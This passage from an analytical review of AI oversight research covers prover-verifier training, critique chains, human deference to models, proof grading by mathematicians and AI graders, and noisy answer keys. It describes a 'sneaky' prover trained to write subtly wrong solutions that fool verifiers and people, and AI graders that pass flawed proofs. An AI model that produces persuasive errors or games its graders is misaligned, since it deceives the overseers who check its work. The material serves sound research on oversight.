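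Kirchner and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of "legibility", their word for how easily a reader can check a solution. That is probably right, but some of the extra errors may have other causes. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, while the answer key covered only the final number. The trained model wrote some incoherent derivations that ended in the right number, and a contractor who followed the instructions and rejected one was counted as wrong.

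Longer solutions are another possible cause. The time limit stayed the same, so contractors may have read less of each one. The problems may have differed too. The researchers left out the roughly one-third of problems on which a model's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong. A better model gets more of the easy problems right every time, so its remaining problems are probably harder.

### Training against a small verifier

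To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to convince a much weaker one. They hoped that a solution that a weak model could check would also be easier for a hurried person. The training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier, a small model that learned from roughly a thousandth as much computation as the large one. It sees solutions with known answers and learns to score the correct ones above the wrong ones.
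2. They train the large model, called the prover, in two roles. As the "helpful" prover it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier scores highly. As the "sneaky" prover it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start both models again from their original state. A trick that worked on the last verifier should now get a low score, so the sneaky prover needs a different one.

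The exact reward depends on how a solution compares with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score of the batch, then

reward = V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or below

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 (invented numbers). The average is 0.5, so the first two have V′ values of 1.5 and 0.5, and the other two have negative values. If the first solution is wrong and the second is correct, a helpful prover receives −1.5 and 0.5 for them, while a sneaky prover receives 1.5 and −0.5. Either prover receives −1 for each of the last two solutions, even if one of them is correct. This discourages the helpful prover from producing correct solutions that the verifier scores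 below average.

The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The style of the programs in CodePrefBench may have given its developers a similar clue.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

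### Helpful and sneaky solutions in front of people

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they were about as accurate as they had been on the starting model's solutions, so the method prevented the loss of legibility but didn't make solutions easier to judge than before. The style did change, though. The starting model wrote that Shawna was 3² = 9 years old, which is correct, without showing where the number came from. After five rounds, the model stated each person's age and the multiplication that produced it.

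According to OpenAI, the method improved accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with the method and 80% with training for correct answers alone. These figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

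Training a model to write checkable solutions may not have to lower its accuracy. The prover had to work out its answer and explain it in the same text, and Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving the two tasks to separate models. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. A solver trained only for correctness reached 57.0% accuracy, and accuracy was 56.9% after a second model rewrote its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. A single model trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3%.

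But Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The translator is supposed to keep the solver's answers, including the 43% that are wrong. If it makes those wrong solutions look tidier, people could accept more of them. An experiment with people would have to measure this before anyone could say the tax is gone.

The sneaky prover's solutions also changed. An early one, for a problem asking how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after Alex sells 60% of them, includes speculation about Alex's motives and relatives and is easy to reject. A later one calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough, but every other step is sensible and someone without a calculator could easily miss the error.

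Contractors were fairly good at judging sneaky solutions, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. This result comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. It had only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the fall in accuracy, but learning can't, because it should have made the contractors better at the later rounds.

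In a separate check, GPT-4 rated short passages of the sneaky solutions. The average passage became sounder over the rounds while the worst passage stayed bad, as one would expect if the flaws were shrinking to a single step. This makes the direction of the contractors' results plausible, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

The same pilot included a prover with no assigned role, which was rewarded only according to the verifier's score, a setup closer to ordinary RLHF. Contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over the rounds, even though the researchers kept retraining the verifier. This suggests that the method needs the reward for correctness, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the pilot had only ten contractors and the same design problems.

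### Critiques of critiques

People who can't judge a solution well on their own might do better with a critique of it, as OpenAI's contractors did with comments on code. They could also read a critique of that critique, which Wen, Lou and colleagues tested in their study of 32 graduates and Chinese school examinations. The study's premise is that judging a critique is easier than writing one, because the critique already identifies the steps that matter.

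At the first level, a person reads two solutions to a question and gives an answer. At the second level, the person also reads two critiques that each compare the solutions. The third level adds two critiques of those critiques. The person always answers the original question, so the researchers can mark every level with the same answer key.

When people wrote all the solutions and critiques, accuracy on moderately difficult mathematics questions rose from 66.3% for someone working alone to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the three levels. But a third-level answer draws on seven people, who contribute two solutions, four critiques and the final judgment. A majority vote of seven people working alone scored 85.9%. Pooling seven attempts therefore accounts for about 20 of the 27 points gained, and the remaining difference is five questions out of 64.

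The more important test used harder questions and material written by a model, because people will need the most help where the model is better than they are. With the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, the results were:

| What the person read | People's accuracy | Accuracy of the model's newest material | People's confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.75% | – | 2.19 |
| Two solutions | 68.75% | 63.28% | 3.38 |
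| Also two critiques | 70.31% | 61.72% | 3.63 |
| Also two critiques of critiques | 65.62% | 64.06% | 3.47 |

The paper reports 64 questions for the tests in which people wrote everything, but doesn't give the number for these tests. The percentages suggest that it was the same. Every human score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 64 (28, 44, 45 and 42), and every model score matches a whole number out of 128, as it would if the model wrote two texts per question.

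With 64 questions, a score of 68.75% has a standard error of

√(0.6875 × 0.3125 / 64) ≈ 0.058

or about 6 percentage points. The improvement from 43.75% to 68.75% is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be luck, but copying one of the model's solutions at random would already have scored about 63%.

People beat the model's newest material by 5.5, 8.6 and 1.6 points. If the human and model scores varied independently, each difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the three gains could be distinguished from chance. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, because the people and the model faced the same questions, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed for one. The largest gain amounts to five or six questions. If people corrected six of the model's answers and got none wrong that the model had right,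 a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they corrected ten and got four wrong, it would occur 18% of the time.

The full results are a little more encouraging. People scored higher than the model's material in all six mathematics comparisons (three levels with each of two models) and in four of six on an English reading test. These comparisons share people and questions, so they aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence. People probably added a little to the model's work, but there's no sign that they added more at the higher levels, where their score rose by one question and then fell by three.

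This may be because the model's critiques were hardly more accurate than its solutions, so a person at the second or third level had more to read but no better information. When people wrote everything, each level passed better material to the next. Wen, Lou and colleagues also tested models without people. Given one correct and one wrong solution, Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from the same family, reached the right answer only 55.5% of the time. When both solutions were wrong, it did so 1.1% of the time. Models in late 2026 would answer these questions easily, so repeating the test would require much harder ones.

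The choice of questions probably made the task easier for people. The researchers removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. When the model always gets a question wrong, every solution is mistaken and the critiques most likely are too, so people have the least help where their judgment would be most valuable. On the remaining questions, the two solutions could contradict each other, which would tell a reader that at least one was wrong.

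### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Someone who knows that a model is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in two experiments, neither of which involved mathematics or code. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (surgery in the second experiment) and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the right one 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

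In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% the model scored by itself. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong, which implies they were right in about 82% of the cases where its original answer was right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the person didn't have to catch the mistake.

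Deferring is not foolish in this situation. Suppose someone's own hunches are right 55% of the time and the model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.75 × 0.45) / (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 71%

A person with only a hunch should therefore side with the model. To do better than the model, they need stronger evidence on some of the questions it gets wrong.

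Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both people working alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants using the chatbot did worse when they had longer conversations with it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many of them answered from their own knowledge where they could and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it involves little checking of the model's reasoning and will help less as models learn more.

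In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first recorded their own guess, then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then did the research. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up when checking its answer. The list didn't help. The group with it scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%.

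People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. For example, a person checking a wrong answer might find that three of its supporting claims are true, count this in its favor, and stop before checking a fourth claim that is false.

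Good research should, on average, make people less sure of a wrong answer, so the result suggests that something went wrong. But bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 might have failed on exactly the questions where the easily found sources are misleading, and those sources would mislead an unbiased researcher too. Comparing people who saw the model's answer with people who didn't, on those questions alone, would help to separate the effect of bias from that of misleading sources.

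Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who researched the questions without any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as the others, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who had seen that answer, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answer held good researchers back. But the narrow spread among those who saw it suggests that they were largely right and wrong on the same questions, as would happen if most of them followed GPT-4. If each had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points.

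Raters may defer less in mathematics, because a derivation contains most of what they need to check it, whereas checking a claim about contract law requires other sources. Seeing more than one answer may also help. In the first experiment, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They moved less towards its original answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. The graduates also saw more than one answer, as they read two solutions to each mathematics question.

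Asking people for their own guess first didn't stop them from following the model in either experiment. But they guessed before doing any research, so these results don't rule out Tufano and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers should finish their own review before they see an AI's.

Deference also becomes harder to detect as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who accepts everything scores 95% but catches no mistakes. A rater who catches half of the mistakes but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers scores about 93%. Ranking raters by overall accuracy would therefore favor the one who accepts everything.

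## Students, mathematicians and expert graders judging proofs

A school mathematics problem ends in a number, so an answer key can show whether a rater judged the solution correctly. The reader of a proof has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the steps together establish the theorem. Researchers in mathematics education began measuring how well people do this long before language models wrote proofs. Their experiments are small, but some tested professional mathematicians. They also found that two competent readers can understand an argument equally well and still disagree about whether it counts as a proof, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with planted bugs.

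### Eight students and four attempted proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking a first course in writing proofs. Each read four short arguments for the same theorem: if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Earlier students had written the arguments for a take-home test, and Selden and Selden count only the first as a proof:

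- Contradiction: suppose n is not a multiple of 3. Then n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k, and in both cases n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The reasoning works, though the writing is clumsy.
- Odd and even: the argument treats odd and even numbers separately, which doesn't help with divisibility by 3, and makes mistakes in both cases.
- Missing step: the argument goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n" without a reason.
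- Converse: the argument starts by assuming that n is a multiple of 3 and in effect shows that n² is one too. That is a different and much easier theorem.

The students could say they were unsure at first, but had to decide by the end of an interview that lasted about an hour.

| | First reading | End of interview |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the valid proof | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Rejected a flawed argument | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
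| Accepted a flawed argument | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Unsure, all arguments | 9 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

On first reading, the students got 15 of the 32 judgments right, and Selden and Selden conclude that they would probably have done about as well by chance. That conclusion seems a little harsh, because it counts every "unsure" as a mistake. The students gave 23 definite verdicts, and 15 of those (65%) were right.

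By the end, the students were right 81% of the time. The interviewer, who also taught their course, never told them which arguments were proofs but kept asking them to explain their reasoning. One student first called the converse argument a proof. She talked it through, fell silent for 30 seconds, and then rejected it because it started in the wrong place. A rater working alone gets no such prompting, so the students' judgments on first reading are probably a better guide to how similar people would rate proofs.

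Most of the faults the students noticed were local, such as a letter used for two different numbers. The converse argument has few such faults, and only two of the eight students rejected it at first. One student said she could "see it better than the rest".

### What mathematicians accept

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same four arguments, plus four harder ones, to eight American mathematics professors. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at a British university. They added an argument about prime numbers and one about the integral of 1/x, and set no time limit.

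| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Converse | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Prime numbers | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Contradiction | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Missing step | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

The first three arguments contain clear mistakes. The one about primes, for example, relies on the false claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. The mathematicians accepted none of these arguments in 36 verdicts, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 (52%).

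Accepting no flawed arguments in 36 verdicts doesn't show that mathematicians never miss a mistake. If the verdicts were independent, a group that wrongly accepts 8% of flawed arguments would still get this result about one time in 20. The arguments were also short and elementary.

The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so the mathematicians did not get these results by reading for longer. Inglis and Alcock tracked both groups' eye movements and found that the students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a sign of working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

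On the other three arguments, the mathematicians split almost evenly. Five of the 12 rejected the proof by contradiction. One complained that its author had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order or explained them. If Selden and Selden's verdict is taken as correct, the mathematicians' false rejection rate was 42%, slightly worse than the first-year students' 39%. The mathematicians are unlikely to have understood the argument less well than the students did, and at least some of them were applying a stricter standard to the writing.

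Weber's interviews show this more clearly for the argument with the missing step. All eight professors noticed that the gap could be filled with the standard theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Five of them rejected the argument anyway, with some reservations. They didn't know whether a student in that course was allowed to assume the theorem. So the professors disagreed over the verdict even though none of them had overlooked anything.

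### Missed errors and different standards

Telling raters about a possible problem in an argument can help show why they disagreed about it. Those who accepted the argument because they missed the problem should change their minds, while those with a looser standard may not. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, tried this with 109 mathematicians and one calculus argument. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians.

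This suggests different standards rather than oversights, although people may also be reluctant to take back a verdict they have just given. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. In a 2016 philosophy seminar talk, *Mathematical proof*, Giaquinto argued that the data don't support such a striking conclusion.

In a later survey, *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but agreed strongly about typical proofs. They also knew that many colleagues might not share their view of the two unusual arguments. Mathematicians' disagreements about proofs may therefore be mostly about unfamiliar methods and how much a writer can leave out.

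In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians read six arguments and evaluated the same text differently depending on whether they thought a student or a fellow mathematician had written it.

The label "incorrect" on a proof is therefore ambiguous, because one rater may have found a false step while another wanted more explanation. A model trained on both labels would learn to judge a mixture of logic and style. Clear instructions about which gaps are allowed would reduce the confusion, but they wouldn't help a rater who misses a false step.

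Weber's transcripts also show how experts can miss a false step. The professors read 225 claims that they could reasonably have questioned, and accepted 122 of them without comment. They accepted another 77 after giving some explanation, and in 19 of these cases they relied on examples. Sometimes an example helped them see a general reason, but in 12 cases they only checked that the claim held for a few numbers. One professor accepted that 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 after working out that 3² + 1 = 10.

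That claim happens to be true, and an experienced mathematician may have good instincts about when one example is enough. But the method will find a false claim only if the claim fails in the easy cases, which is also the weakness of the simple tests that Wen and colleagues' students ran on programs.

### Thirteen judges and 5,062 AI-written proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected expert verdicts on AI-written proofs on a much larger scale. Their 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Over four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs by six language models, covering 1,010 competition problems. With proofs graded by two judges counted twice, each judge averaged about 430 verdicts, or 15 a day.

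The judges saw the problem, the proof and any official solution, but not the name of the model. They marked the proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. Guidelines told them which omissions were acceptable in a correct proof, a question that had troubled Weber's professors. They could also abstain if a proof was too convoluted, or flag their verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. The abstentions probably removed some of the proofs they were most likely to misjudge.

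About 43% of the proofs in the collection are labeled correct. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the researchers analyzed, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 wrote all but five of those. Judges therefore almost always had to find the mistake in a text written as a complete proof.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error, which better instructions could not have prevented. Weber's professors, by contrast, had noticed the same gap but disagreed about how to treat it. The guidelines seem to have prevented most disagreements of that kind.

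### From 90.4% agreement to a 5% error rate

No test suite or proof checker settled which of these proofs were correct. Dekoninck and colleagues instead estimated the judges' accuracy from their agreement. Suppose that each judge is wrong with probability p, and that the two judges' mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

Multiplying out gives 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, and the smaller solution is

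p = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.096)) / 2 ≈ 0.051

Dekoninck and colleagues report an error rate of 5% and describe the label noise as low. The other solution, about 95%, would mean the judges were nearly always wrong.

With about 500 proofs graded twice, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is roughly 88% to 93%, which corresponds to an error rate between 3.6% and 6.5%.

The assumption of independence matters more. The judges' average error rate can't be lower than 4.8%, half their rate of disagreement, so the estimate of 5.1% is close to the lowest value the data allow. The estimate would be higher if the judges made some of the same mistakes.

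Imagine that 5% of the proofs contain a flaw so subtle that every judge misses it. The judges will agree about all of these. The disagreements must then come from the other 95% of the proofs, where each judge is independently wrong with some probability q:

0.95 × 2q(1 − q) = 0.096

This gives a q of about 5.3%. Each judge gets about 5% of the proofs wrong along with everyone else, and about another 5% wrong independently (0.95 × 5.3%). The total error rate is about 10%, twice the published estimate, but the agreement rate is still 90.4%. Grading more proofs twice would not reveal the difference.

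The shared mistakes could also be less extreme. Suppose the judges are never wrong about 80% of the proofs, but each is independently wrong 40% of the time about the other 20%. They will disagree on 0.2 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6% of the proofs, exactly as observed, and their average error rate will be 8%. Some proofs are surely harder to judge than others, so this example seems more realistic than a uniform 5% error rate. The true error rate is probably higher than the published one, but it is hard to say by how much.

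An average can also hide which kind of mistake the judges made. If the disagreements came only from overlooked errors, the judges never rejected a correct proof and all their mistakes were false acceptances. Taking 57% of the proofs to be wrong, as the labels suggest, their false acceptance rate a would satisfy

0.57 × 2a(1 − a) = 0.096

so a would be about 9%, even with independent mistakes. This is still far better than the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues, who accepted between 30% and 48% of the wrong ones. But those students faced a test suite, while the 9% is an inference from how often two people agreed.

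### When the labels become the answer key

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) treats the 90.4% agreement rate as the judges' accuracy and concludes that the labels are too noisy for testing the strongest AI graders. But if each judge were right 90.4% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two judges would agree on only about 83% of the proofs. The judges' accuracy could still be close to 90.4%, but only if they shared many of their mistakes.

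Dekoninck and colleagues also list 90.4% as the human score in a table of AI graders' accuracy. GPT-5 scored 89.3% in a single attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote of five. These figures all measure how often a grader's verdict matches a human judge's label. They show that GPT-5's verdicts matched a human judge's about as often as a second judge's did, but not that either was right 90% of the time.

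The labels also limit what such a test can measure. If 5% to 10% of them are wrong, a perfect grader would score 90% to 95%, and a grader that missed the same errors as the judges could score higher. GPT-5 already scores close to 90%. A higher score might mean that an AI grader is finding more errors, or that it has become better at predicting what these judges would overlook.

A grader can also score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejects any proof of a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepts any other proof only if it contains a line of three dashes. The rule matched 65% of the labels in the test portion. Rejecting every proof would have done almost as well, since 64% of the proofs there were labeled incorrect.

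In their other, more worrying example, a small classifier that had only a numerical summary of each problem and proof reached 75%. They attribute results like these to imbalances in the data, such as models often failing at geometry. The dashes predicted correctness because OpenAI's models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used them to separate sections. Removing a model's name from a proof doesn't remove such habits, so a judge who has graded hundreds of proofs could learn to recognize them too.

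### A list of possible problems from o4-mini

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them summaries of each proof written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which pointed out possible gaps and missing steps without giving a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

To check for bias, the researchers had o4-mini grade proofs and compared how often the judges agreed with its grades before and after the judges began seeing the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

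The check is weaker than it seems, because the judges should have agreed with o4-mini more often if the summaries led them to real errors they would otherwise have missed, but also if they stopped looking for errors that it didn't list. Finding no change could mean that the summaries had little effect on the verdicts, or that the comparison was too small to detect an effect. Neither possibility confirms the judges' impression that they had become more accurate.

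Two judges who read the same summary might also both miss an error it doesn't list. That would raise their agreement and lower the estimated error rate without making either judge more accurate. The risk is greatest for o4-mini's own proofs, which make up almost a third of the collection. When o4-mini graded proofs by four models, it matched the human labels on 81% of its own proofs, compared with 83% to 87% for the other three models.

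OpenAI's study of misleading summaries gives a better idea of what such help can do, because the researchers knew which flaw each reviewer was supposed to find. In a similar study of proofs, mathematicians could plant errors in correct proofs, and researchers could show an AI's list of issues to half of the judges.

### Where experts and AI graders diverge

The competition problems in the Open Proof Corpus are mostly at high-school level. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs. The experts ranged from people who had taken PhD-level courses to people with doctorates, and each worked only on problems in their own area. Two experts graded each problem's proofs independently whenever possible, and a third settled any disagreement.

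The experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof when the time of all its graders is added together. They scored each proof from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass and allowed only small gaps in the explanation. Their instructions were to give full credit for any complete argument, even one that differed from the reference solution.

Seven AI graders then scored the same proofs, and several gave much higher scores than the experts. Average scores were higher by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

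The experts failed 32.3% of the proofs and Llama failed only 9.8%, so Llama must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed ((32.3 − 9.8) / 32.3). This minimum assumes that the experts also failed every proof that Llama failed. If Llama failed some proofs that the experts passed, the share is higher.

In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, GPT-5 agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other. This is compatible with the QEDBench result, because the graders that inflated scores the most there were different models judging harder mathematics on a finer scale. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so their exact scores matter less than the fact that they graded too generously. An AI grader that passes bad proofs makes the same kind of mistake as the human raters who accepted too many wrong programs.

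QEDBench treats the experts' scores as the truth, so it can't show how often the experts were wrong. An AI grader that noticed a flaw both experts had missed would be marked wrong. Two experts grade each proof independently and a third settles disputes, which should make the scores more reliable than a single expert's. But the third expert reads a proof only if the first two disagree, so if both miss a flaw and agree on the score, nobody corrects it.

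The experts' scores also varied widely by subject. They passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations but only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models do well where a proof follows a standard method and badly where they have to construct something new. A rater who trusted the model because of its proofs about differential equations would often be wrong to trust it in combinatorics.

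### Finding the step that fails

A correct verdict doesn't show that the rater found the mistake. Weber describes an earlier experiment by Alcock and Weber in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the branch of mathematics behind calculus. Six of them (46%) rejected it, but only two (15%) gave a legitimate mathematical reason.

Researchers who train models on individual steps need people to find where a solution goes wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known dataset of this kind, PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels for single steps in AI-written solutions to competition problems. Mahdavi and colleagues mention ProcessBench as another early dataset for errors in reasoning. Both datasets use the human labels as the answer key, so a model's score against them doesn't measure how accurate the people were.

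High accuracy on single steps can go with much lower accuracy in finding the first mistake. Suppose an annotator correctly labels 98% of sound steps and catches 70% of faulty ones (these numbers are invented), and a solution first goes wrong at step six. The annotator has to approve the first five steps and then reject the sixth. The chance of doing both is

0.98⁵ × 0.70 ≈ 63%

If nine steps in ten are sound, the same annotator would label about 95% of steps correctly (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%). That figure would look reassuring in a description of the dataset, even though the annotator would misplace or miss more than a third of first errors that occur at step six.

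Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments on helping people oversee AI measure only whether the final verdict is correct. So they built five datasets in which experts either confirmed that a long solution was correct or identified its specific errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts did better than the best models tested at the time on some tasks. A study using such data could give credit only to raters who reject a solution for the right reason, as Alcock and Weber did.

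### Research mathematics in 2026

Graders can check competition and course problems against known solutions, but for a new result in research mathematics there may be no solution to compare the proof with. In 2026, a group of leading mathematicians partly got around this with a challenge called First Proof. They gave AI systems a week to solve new problems from their own research, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the first batch contained ten questions that members of the team had solved but not published.

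The organizers therefore had their own proof for each question, and no AI system could have found it online. Having that proof makes a wrong answer easy to spot. It helps less when an AI system reaches the right conclusion with a different argument, because someone still has to read that argument line by line.

In October 2026, OpenAI made this reading problem much larger by posting 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, reported that month that OpenAI had withdrawn three of them over a sign error the day after posting them. In November, the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

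The mistake in the withdrawn papers got past whatever checks came before publication. Readers are supposed to be good at finding local slips such as sign errors. Selden and Selden's students noticed small algebraic faults more readily than an argument that proved the wrong theorem. But a reader of a long paper has to check thousands of such details, and one wrong sign can invalidate everything that follows.

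Three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, had mistakes that somebody found, and that OpenAI acted on, within a day. This figure can't be used to measure the collection's error rate or the readers' accuracy, because nobody knows how many mistakes there were to find.

About 400 of the papers came without checkable code, so people have to read them to judge whether they are correct. At the pace of the QEDBench experts, checking 400 proofs would take about 300 hours, and a research paper surely takes far longer than a course exercise. Weber's eight professors worked for up to 45 minutes on four arguments at the level of an advanced undergraduate course, and only two of them finished all four.

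Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that some mathematicians are sometimes convinced by examples or by the authority of a source, and that they are not always fully convinced by a proof they have read. An author's reputation can be useful evidence when a paper is too long to check completely. Reputation is harder to use when one model has written hundreds of papers in different fields, particularly if its wrong derivations are worded as confidently as its correct ones.

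For the roughly 325 papers with code, the human reader mainly has to compare the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, with the theorem in the paper. This takes much less time, but a reader can still approve a valid proof of a different statement, as Selden and Selden's students did with the converse argument.

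## How far the tests and answer keys can be trusted

Most of the error rates so far depend on tests or answer keys that can be wrong. If a test suite passes a faulty program and a rater rejects it, researchers record a false rejection, even though the rater was right.

Suppose a rater is truly right about 90% of items, and the key has the wrong label for 5% of them, independently of the rater's verdict. The rater matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

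0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The rater therefore scores 86%. A perfect rater would score 95%, while one who is right 60% of the time would lose only a point, so mistakes in the key make good and bad raters look more alike. Researchers who know the key's error rate e can work back from the score s:

true accuracy = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 5% of the correctness pairs in CodePrefBench had the wrong label, the developers' measured score of 84.9% would mean a true score of 88.8%.

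The measured score depends heavily on the assumption that the key's errors are independent of the rater's. A rater who is right 90% of the time scores 95% if the key is wrong only on items the rater also gets wrong, and 85% if the key is wrong only on items the rater gets right. A bug that escapes both the test suite and the rater's own few tests raises the score, while a test that fails valid programs for an arbitrary reason probably lowers it.

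### Test suites that pass wrong programs

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how much a short test suite can miss. They took HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small Python tasks, and raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. Their tool, EvalPlus, has ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for a task and then generates many more by making small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. A program fails if its output differs from a reference solution's.

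GPT-4 passed the original tests on 88.4% of the tasks but the extended tests on only 76.2%. So about 20 of the 145 programs (14%) that passed the original tests were wrong. Across 26 models, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, with the largest drop when a model had 100 attempts at each task.

One of these programs, written by ChatGPT, was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. With small inputs the numbers often come out sorted anyway, so the program passed every original test, but it fails when both lists are 6, 8, 1.

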